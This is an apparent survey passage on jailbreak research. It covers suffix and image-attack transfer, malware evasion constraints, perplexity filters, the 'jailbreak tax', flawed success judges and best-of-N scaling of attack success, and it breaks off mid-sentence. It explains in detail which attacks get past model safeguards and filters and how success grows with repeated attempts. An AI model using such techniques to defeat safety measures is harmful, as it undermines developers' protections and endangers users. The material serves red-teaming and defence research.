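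Many companies fine-tune an open model for their own product. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built suffixes on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. The suffixes worked much better on descendants of the model they were built on than on descendants of unrelated models. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download its parent.

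An outsider can estimate how similar models are from their replies alone. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by how they answered the same prompts. A new model's position among the others helped predict what share of jailbreak attempts would succeed on it. Harmless prompts worked about as well for this as a typical category of harmful ones. These predictions concern general susceptibility, not whether a particular attack transfers. Defences also transferred between models. A protective prompt tuned on the model most similar to the target reduced successful attacks more than one tuned on a model from the target's provider.

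### Suffixes that did not prove universal

Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on adversarial suffixes had suggested that attacks transfer easily between language models. They built suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suffixes succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

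Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack with 13 open models as targets. They measured how much each suffix increased harmful replies compared with the same requests without a suffix, and judged the replies with a trained classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases. Suffixes built on the Vicuna models transferred to some targets, such as Guanaco 7B, but on average had no effect on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B. They could still reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4.

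The resistant models had all gone through preference optimisation, while the others had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. Using a surrogate from the same model family didn't help much either, since suffixes built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B and vice versa. These failures seem to be only weak evidence against the similarity account, because many of the suffixes were weak even against the models they were built on. Those built on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer. Geisler and colleagues later had far more success against Llama 2 7B by changing the attack's objective, which suggests that the 2024 failures were partly due to weak attacks.

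Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied model activations to find what makes a suffix transfer. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, and measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they weren't built for. The size of the push was the strongest of the three predictors they tested jointly in every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix built for one would work on the other.

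Most of that analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model, but Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B on Qwen 2.5 3B, and the reverse. From Llama to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other features at their averages. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that they found no significant predictors.

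Gradient alignment can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. The targets' gradients may differ in size, but their different starting margins are a simpler explanation. Li and Liu measured a median gap between refusal and compliance of 12.7 for Llama 3.2 1B. A suffix that lowers the gap by 5 would leave that model at 7.7, still a firm refusal, but would take a small Qwen 2.5 model from 1.5 to −3.5, which favors compliance. The theory predicts how far an attack moves the target's score, but the attack's success also depends on where the score started.

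### Why images transferred worse than text

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can adjust a picture's pixels so that the model answers harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found little transfer of these pictures among more than 40 open models, although researchers had expected it because attacks on image classifiers transfer well. Every picture worked on the model it was built on, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models had the same vision component or language model. A picture built on eight models at once fooled all eight but still failed on the rest.

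In these experiments, attack images transferred partially, and only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one received extra training data, an image made to attack one model raised the other's rate of harmful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually removed the effect. An image made using eight near-copies of the target worked almost perfectly, except when the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

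*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contrast between text and images to where the attack enters the model. As an analogy, two spreadsheets can calculate the same result with their intermediate columns in a different order. Changing an input has the same effect on both, but overwriting the third intermediate column has a different effect in each, because that column holds different quantities.

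In their mathematical version, a model turns an input into a vector of H numbers and takes a weighted sum of them with weights w. A second model computes exactly the same outputs, but with its internal vectors rotated by a matrix Q. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds the best change for the first model directly to the internal vector of the second, the effect on the second model as a fraction of the effect on the first is

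R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This is alignment again, now between internal vectors instead of input gradients. For a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions that is roughly 1.2%, so almost nothing carries over.

Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures act like changes to a model's internal vectors. In the models they studied, a trained connector converts the picture into vectors and passes them to the language model alongside the text. Each model's connector learns a different mapping from pictures to vectors, so a picture tuned to one connector has little effect through another. Models may also have different token vocabularies, but they all receive the same words as input.

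The experiments mostly support this. Text suffixes built on two vision-language models had success rates of up to 100% on some of 14 other models, but failed on others. The reverse case used "soft prompts", which attack a text model through its internal vectors and don't correspond to any words. These almost never transferred between independently developed models, whose activations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Between 13 versions of a single Llama model, fine-tuned in different ways, the similarity was above 0.9 and the attacks transferred consistently. But the soft prompts varied a lot in strength from one run to the next, and real models differ by more than a rotation.

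Image attacks have since improved. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single open model to build images that also worked on models from other families. This shows that the barrier to transfer was less general than it looked in 2024, though it doesn't contradict the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had said such attacks might exist. Cui and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a smoother loss, which they got by rewarding replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

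### Large and small models

An attacker who can't run a large model may develop attacks on a small one, so transfer from small models to large ones is a clear concern. Cai and colleagues studied transfer from large models to small ones because defenders could use it. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models, two of them with about 70 billion parameters, and tested them on six small models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. How often the prompts transferred varied with the models and attack methods. But when a small model answered the same prompt several times, the share of unsafe replies tended to differ between jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

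That was enough to build a warning system. Small models draft replies to each prompt, and a guard classifier reads the prompt and the drafts before the large model runs. Compared with the same guard reading only the prompt, this lowered the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% for two kinds of attack, though the benefit varied greatly from case to case (standard deviation 32.9%). Both setups accepted 98% of harmless prompts.

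An unsafe draft doesn't necessarily mean that the attack transferred, because some very small models may have little safety training and might have answered the request without the attack. This hardly matters to the defender as long as the drafts help the guard recognise an attack, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence about why attacks transfer.

Differences in safety training may affect transfer more than differences in size. In Ball and colleagues' test, the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, was harder to jailbreak, and the suffixes developed on it transferred better. *SoK* reports a similar asymmetry across a wider range of attacks. Attackers with access to an advanced model can use it to develop attacks that put models with weaker safeguards at greater risk.

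### What remains untested on language models

Alignment is the only one of the three factors that researchers have tested much on language models, and they have always used substitutes for it. Angell and colleagues compared neighbouring prompts, Gupta and colleagues compared activations, and Tan and colleagues used common ancestry. All three found that attacks transfer better between more similar models, and in two of the studies the researchers themselves made the models similar. None of these results depends on the cosine between input gradients, which is the quantity in the formula, so they support the general idea more than the exact bound.

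The evidence on gradient size is indirect. In Meade and colleagues' tests, models trained by preference optimisation resisted both suffixes optimised directly against them and suffixes transferred from other models. Smaller gradients would explain this, but so would larger margins, and success rates alone don't show which is responsible.

There is some indirect evidence on variance. If part of each surrogate's loss is shared with the target's and the rest is specific to that surrogate, averaging over several surrogates should cancel out much of the specific part. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) combined the losses of three surrogates and got better results on closed models than with one, particularly on Claude and OpenAI's o1. Schaeffer and colleagues' ensembles of eight gained nothing unless the models were near-copies of the target. Both results make sense if averaging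 helps only when the surrogates and the target have something in common, but then the benefit may come from better alignment with the target as much as from lower variance. Cui and colleagues' smoother loss is also related to variance, but they smoothed the attack's objective and didn't measure how the loss changes when someone retrains the surrogate.

The advantage of simpler surrogates appears to be untested on language models. A fair test would involve training the same language model several times, with different amounts of regularisation and different samples of data, and comparing how well attacks built on each version transfer. Using a smaller model as the simpler surrogate wouldn't be enough, because Demontis and colleagues' claim is about how strongly a model is regularised, and models of different sizes usually differ in their training as well. Training so many versions would be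 expensive, but a first attempt could use small models throughout.

The third prediction therefore holds only in part. Attacks transfer between language models, most reliably between closely related ones. For an arbitrary pair, an attacker should expect to fail more often than not. In *SoK*'s comparison, even the attack that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% on other models.

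## What an attacker must preserve

An attack can get past a filter and still be useless. People have to be able to read the offer in a spam email, and malware has to run on the victim's machine. The fourth prediction is that the need to keep an attack working limits what an attacker can change. When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors, they expressed this limit as a rule that no keyword count could fall. But the attacker has to deliver a file, and can't always turn a list of keyword counts back into one that works.

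### From numbers back to files

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space of actual emails, apps and documents from the feature space of the lists of numbers that represent them. A function φ converts an object z into its features, x = φ(z). A gradient attack looks for a change δ that gives x + δ a low score. For software, φ generally has no inverse, so the attacker has no method for building a program with exactly the features x + δ, and such a program may not exist.

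The attacker therefore has to edit z itself, and edits have side effects. A piece of code added to an app may need other code to work, and that extra code has features too. If T is the sequence of edits and η is the unintended change in the features, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose an app scores 1.0 and the attacker adds a feature with a weight of −1.5, expecting a score of −0.5. If the code needed for that feature also adds features with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it. Aiming further past the decision boundary would have left a margin for the extra features, which is another argument for maximum-confidence attacks.

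Pierazzi and colleagues describe the feasible set with four constraints. The attacker must have a way to make the edits, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. An earlier Android attack failed the last constraint. It added permissions that the app never used, so the malware still worked, but a defender could strip them out.

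An attack on real objects is possible only if an attack exists in the feature space. An attack in the feature space guarantees a real one if the attacker can set the features to any permitted values through valid edits. Otherwise the attacker has to search for one, and the difficulty depends partly on the file format. PDF makes the search easier. As Maiorca and colleagues explain, a PDF reader finds objects through a table of their positions and ignores any object missing from the table. A file can therefore contain material that the reader never opens but that a poorly designed detector might count.

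The constraints were a weak defence for Android apps too. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of about 170,000 apps to test Drebin and the version of it with limits on its weights. Their attack copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure it never ran. Leaving aside apps on which the editing software crashed, every altered app evaded the targeted detector, and altering one usually took less than 100 seconds. They checked that the apps installed and started, but not that every part still worked.

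The earlier finding about even weights relied on counting changed features, which overestimated how much harder the attacker's job had become. Limiting Drebin's weights raised the number of features an attacker had to change here too, but one piece of copied code can add many features at once. The apps that evaded the hardened detector differed little in size and other visible statistics from those that evaded the original.

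### Why image research settled on distance

Pictures avoid most of these difficulties. An attacker can change any pixel without side effects on the others, so almost any attack in the feature space is also an attack on a real picture. The remaining requirements are that a picture of a cat must still show a cat and shouldn't look altered. No program can check these reliably, because a program that could always detect whether a picture still showed a cat would be a perfect classifier.

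Researchers therefore settled for the limit on distance, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, which a computer can check. Pierazzi and colleagues compared attacks from different fields and found that image researchers used this limit both to preserve the picture's meaning and to keep the change invisible. The limit is only a rough substitute for either requirement. For example, shifting a photo sideways by a few pixels leaves its subject unchanged but can put it far outside the limit. However, everyone can test against the same limit. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) credits this agreement with much of the progress on robust image classifiers, but adds that it held back work on other kinds of limit.

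### The constraint moves to the reply

As Rando and colleagues pointed out, a jailbreaker may send any prompt at all. What has to work is the reply. If q is the original request, the attacker's problem is

find any prompt p such that U(y, q) ≥ u, where y is the model's reply to p

Here U measures how useful the reply is to someone who wanted an answer to q, and u is the lowest usefulness the attacker will accept. Geisler and colleagues' harm-based objective is a version of this, with a judge's score in place of U.

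The attacker still can't change the prompt arbitrarily, because the model has to recover the request from it. An attacker might disguise a question so well that the model neither refuses it nor interprets it correctly. It is also harder to check whether an answer is useful than whether malware works. An analyst can run a malicious file in isolation and watch what it does, but judging a set of weapon instructions takes expertise that most researchers and most attackers don't have.

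### A limit based on ordinary text

Boreiko and colleagues tried to put a measurable limit back on the prompt. A jailbreak has no original that it must stay close to, so they required it to resemble ordinary text instead. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other writing. If C is the count, the probability of a token given the one before it is

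P(w_n | w_{n−1}) = C(w_{n−1}, w_n) / C(w_{n−1})

They added one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the collection wouldn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is then

PPL = ( ∏ 1 / P(w_n | w_{n−1}) )^(1/7), with n running from 2 to 8

Perplexity here is a kind of average of how surprising each pair of adjacent tokens is. A prompt is allowed if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. This allows an odd word but not a string of gibberish. For example, suppose seven pairs each have a probability of one in a thousand, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. Replacing one of them with a pair with a probability of one in a billion raises the perplexity to about 7,200, which still passes. Replacing two raises it to about 52,000, which fails.

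They tested the limit on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The limit blocked nearly all the suffixes from GCG and from PRS, a method that finds a suffix by random search and puts the request in a fixed template. They then changed both attacks to use only tokens that kept the prompt within the limit. Having to write ordinary-looking text evidently hinders an attacker little. The average success rate of PRS fell only from 89% to 82%, and that of GCG from 28% to 24%. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in fluent prose, succeeded 13% of the time with or without the limit.

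A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. When the threshold let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. Even the original threshold caused problems in some languages, because the collection was mostly English. It rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29% in German, 68.7% in Finnish and none in Chinese.

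The limit is still useful for comparison because it is the same for every target model and takes only a table lookup to check. Filters that use the target model's own perplexity let through the same share of attacks, 62% on Llama 2 7B, but finding them took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter looks safer than it is, because an attack that runs out of computing budget looks the same as one that can't work.

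But the perplexity limit resembles the distance rule for images more than the constraints on malware, because it doesn't correspond to anything the attacker needs. A malware author needs the file to keep working, whereas a jailbreaker writes ordinary text only because a filter requires it. Pairs of tokens also carry little information about meaning, so a fluent prompt that no longer contains the original question will pass.

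### The jailbreak tax

To find out what a jailbreak does to the quality of an answer, one needs questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got both by making models refuse harmless questions. They told a model in its system prompt not to answer questions about maths or biology, or fine-tuned it to refuse them. They then jailbroke the model and compared its accuracy with that of the original:

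tax = (A_base − A_jailbroken) / A_base

Only replies that contain an answer count towards A_jailbroken, so the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the attack works.

For a more realistic test, they had GPT-4o reword school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused these problems because of its own safety training. The rewording might have made the problems harder, so they also made a version with harmless but equally strange subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model solved in that version.

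"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though not every attack on every model. The main tests were 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP and 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under an attack. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 94% of the maths problems. When it was instructed to refuse maths and PAIR got around the instruction, it solved only about 8%, a tax of 91%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions, had little effect on the same model's accuracy. Countermanding the instruction in the system prompt had no effect, so the losses came from the attacks and not from the refusal training.

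An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of the quality of the answers. GCG and TAP (a branching version of PAIR) had similar success rates on GSM8K but very different taxes. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the highest tax on that model was 26%. The tax didn't consistently rise with the difficulty of the maths problems or fall with model size.

A wrong answer may also look right. In one test, a jailbroken model had to work out how much more one worker had earned than another, with pay measured in kilograms of cargo. It explained its reasoning in full but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. That arithmetic is easy to check, but an attacker who needs a model's help with biology may have no way to spot a similar mistake.

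### Smaller losses in stronger models

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, reported a much less reassuring result. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and professional testers, and 19 of the 28 hide the request in a code or cipher. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, mainly about biology. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the weakest model and for the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

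| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, average with jailbreaks | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, average with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

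Jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1% and Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from one test, CloningScenarios, and its average loss on the other four was about 3.5%. One jailbreak, a prefix found by automated search, reduced Opus's accuracy by 2% and got past Anthropic's guard classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety case shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

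The two studies differ partly because they used different models, and stronger models are better at decoding disguised questions. In a sample of GPQA Diamond transcripts, decoding the question successfully had a correlation of 0.79 with answering it successfully, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The two studies also used different attacks. The highest jailbreak taxes in 2025 came from PAIR and TAP, whose rewriting may alter the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, not to change the question, but it may have done so anyway. The 2026 study used fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the whole question in recoverable form. This may also explain why model size helped in only one of the studies, since a stronger model is better at decoding a cipher but can't recover information that a rewrite has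 removed. The two studies had fairly similar results for attacks that left the question intact. Many-shot prompts had a low tax in 2025, and GCG suffixes had almost none in 2026.

The measured loss also depends on the test. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. The model without a jailbreak got the same ten tries, but some of the phrasings help mainly with encoded questions. Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible loss, because a model that guesses among four options still gets about a quarter right, whereas its score on GSM8K can fall almost to zero. Neither study ran PAIR or TAP on the newest models, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the attacks.

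Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-answering tests. They consider this result preliminary. The agents often stopped using the cipher, which a monitor would detect, and a skilled attacker could probably adapt the jailbreaks better.

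The fourth prediction is mostly wrong about the prompt and partly right about the reply. Attackers can write almost anything in the prompt, but some disguises make the answer they want worse. Unlike a broken PDF, which stays broken however good the PDF reader is, this problem has been shrinking as models improve.

### Judges that count any answer

If jailbroken answers are often poor, a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will overcount successes. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found this problem when they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its reported success rate on GPT-4 was 43%, but the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent.

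Five people rated 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts, and their ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the replies by searching for refusal phrases gave results that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. For jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, the ranking from this method had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked higher tended to be the ones that people rated lower.

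Another experiment suggests why. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Any drop in the quality of its answers therefore had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's abilities. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore scores these attacks highest, even though they tend to produce the worst answers.

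The StrongREJECT judge also takes quality into account. With "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, its formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply that complies but is rated only 0.2 for being specific and 0.4 for being convincing scores 0.3. A search for refusal phrases would count the same reply as a full success. This judge's average error on the human-rated replies was close to zero, as was the HarmBench judge's.

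Those averages included many plain refusals, which are easy to score. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o mini and kept 330 replies that contained no refusal phrase. They had people label each reply as a success only if it gave a complete answer to the original request. Only 73 of the replies (22%) qualified, whereas a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would have reported 100%.

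Judges from published studies did badly on this set. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark found 72 of the 73 successes but also labeled 233 failures as successes. StrongREJECT found only about a quarter of the successes. A third judge, built on a guard classifier, labeled every reply a failure, yet its labels matched the human ones 78% of the time because most of the replies were failures. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose a judge. A stronger underlying model doesn't reliably help, since StrongREJECT found none of the successes when it ran on GPT-5.1.

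Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, first extracts the parts of a reply that bear on the original request and discards the role-play, code or other padding that the jailbreak introduced. It then decides whether what remains answers the request. It agreed with the human labels on 97% of the replies in the team's own test set, under the team's own strict definition of success. By that definition, a reply that supplied only the hardest step of a dangerous procedure would count as a failure, although that step might be all that an attacker was missing.

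With a smaller version of JailMeter as the judge, attack success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones. But small models sometimes had lower rates than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and answered something else. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to be useful to the attacker, rather than because it refuses well.

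## Attack strength and the security evaluation curve

The fifth prediction is that no single error rate can describe a system's security, because the error rate depends on how strong the attack is. Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate describes only one level of effort. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on the fiftieth try, and an attacker can find prompts in a week that they would miss in ten minutes.

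### Plotting error against effort

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (first published in 2014), turned this idea into a procedure. The classifier's designer writes down the threat model, then simulates the attack several times, allowing more changes each time, and plots the classifier's performance against the number of changes allowed to produce a security evaluation curve. The left end of the curve, where the attacker changes nothing, shows the result of the ordinary accuracy test.

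The designer also has to control for false positives, since a filter that blocks all mail would catch all the spam too. Biggio and colleagues did this in the PDF experiment by fixing the false positive rate. The 2014 paper instead averaged the share of spam caught across all thresholds that block at most 10% of legitimate mail.

One study compared eight linear spam filters, built with two training methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The attacker knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each spam. Without an attack, the filters performed almost equally well, so an accuracy test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Their curves separated as the attacker changed more words. Every filter eventually let all the spam through, at between 30 and 50 changed words, but until then one filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary performed better under attack than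 the others.

Attack strength can also depend on the kind of attack. Another test simulated a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint, with its threshold set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to forge both. The paper acknowledges that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

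The security evaluation curves of two classifiers can cross. The paper gives the example of a detector of hostile network traffic, tested with two settings under a poisoning attack. The setting that was slightly more accurate without an attack became the less accurate one once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The other setting's accuracy hardly changed until that share passed 30%. The first setting had fitted the detector's score tightly around individual training examples, so each planted example made similar hostile traffic look normal.

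Biggio and Roli describe a comparable result for evasion. They gave the robot vision system a defence that rejects images too unlike its training examples. The defence caused a few extra mistakes on ordinary images, helped against attacks that made small changes to an image, and stopped helping when the changes were large. Testing at only one attack strength would have missed part of this pattern.

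### Two models that change places

For a chat model, the simplest measure of attack strength is the number of attempts per request. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to any harmful request with probability 0.01 on each attempt. Model B is less even. It answers 5% of harmful requests with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other 95% with probability 0.0001. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

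1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker who makes one attempt per request succeeds on 1.0% of requests with A and 2.5% with B (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0001). The table shows how these rates change with more attempts.

| Attempts per request | Success rate on model A | Success rate on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 14% |
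| 10,000 | almost 100% | 65% |

A looks safer in a test that allows one attempt, but B looks far safer in a test that allows 100. Limiting retries would protect A but do little for the 5% of requests where B is weak. B's developer can find those requests with a handful of tests and train the model on them, whereas A has no particular weak spot to fix.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the success curves of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini cross. One attack used a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and the other made random changes to the letters of the request. The random changes did worse with one attempt but had overtaken the trained attacker by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

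### Success over thousands of attempts

The random-change attack comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times and checked by hand the replies their judge flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once with the original wording succeeded on 0.6% of requests. With random changes, 100 attempts succeeded on 41% and 10,000 attempts on 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts succeeded on 50% and cost about $9.

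The curves for most models roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. That would put the success rate at about 62% after 1,000 attempts. The formula was useful for forecasting. When Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts.

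Repetition explains only part of the attack's success. In a comparison on three models with 500 attempts per request, altering the prompts gave at least 3.5 times the success rate of repeating the original wording. Repeating the original hardly helped when the models always chose the most likely token. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues in general that N attempts count as N only if they are genuinely different, which requires randomness in the prompts, the target or its defences. It recommends reporting the number of distinct replies divided by N. A ratio near zero means the attacker has mostly repeated the same experiment.

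A successful prompt found in 10,000 attempts may also be unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. For this reason, *SoK* warns that an attack with a high success rate can still be hard to reproduce.

### Why the curve bends

For a single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially as N grows. The measured curves level off much sooner because they average over requests with different values of p. Attacks succeed on the easy requests first, leaving the hard ones.

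If f(p) describes how common each value of p is, the share of requests that still resist after N attempts is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

If every value of p is equally common, the integral is 1/(N + 1), so 10% of requests still have not succeeded after 9 attempts, and 1% have not after 99. If every request had p = 0.5 instead, the success rate at one attempt would be the same, but only 0.2% of requests would not have succeeded after 9 attempts.

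When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to 1 for requests with p well below 1/N and close to 0 for those with p well above it. F(N) is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. At large N, the curve depends almost entirely on how many requests have a very small p, and a test with one attempt reveals almost nothing about them.

Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

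f(p) ∝ p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The share of requests with p below 1/N is then proportional to N^(−α), which gives a power law:

F(N) ≈ C · N^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β. A larger α means that fewer requests are very hard and resistance falls faster. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this law nearly matches the one that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

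The formula can also forecast the results of further attempts. If F(n) is the share of requests on which all n attempts fail, then F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^α. With α = 0.4, if 100 attempts all fail on 20% of requests, 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 8%. Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

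A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.0 points. It treats any request with no successful jailbreak in the first 100 attempts as impossible to jailbreak. But at p = 0.005, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail and a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds.

### A power law or something steeper

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli disputes the power law. He treats a harmful answer as the crossing of a barrier of height E, so that a request's average chance of success per attempt is

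p = e^(−E)

The height varies between requests and approximately follows a normal distribution, so p is approximately log-normal. For Qwen2.5 7B, the fitted heights have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request therefore succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts, and one that is two standard deviations harder succeeds on about 0.04%.

The spread matters as much as the mean. For the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, the fitted mean is 3.07 and the standard deviation only 0.55. The fitted values for the two models imply that an attacker with one attempt succeeds on roughly 5% of requests on either model. After 100 attempts, the attacker would still have failed on about a third of the requests on the 7B model, but on only about 3% on the 3B model. The success rate after one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rest of the curve. These results don't show which model is safer, because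 Biroli set the size of the random changes separately for each one.

A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests that still resist falls increasingly faster than a power law. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts cuts the remaining share by 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an exponent of 2.

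Biroli fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts on the two Qwen models and predicted the share of requests that would resist up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta predictions by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The log-normal also did better with a stricter judge.

A third proposal, which Biroli attributes to Halder and colleagues (2026), is that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli argues that this can happen simply because a test set is finite. Once only the hardest of P requests still resists, the curve for the whole set becomes that request's own curve:

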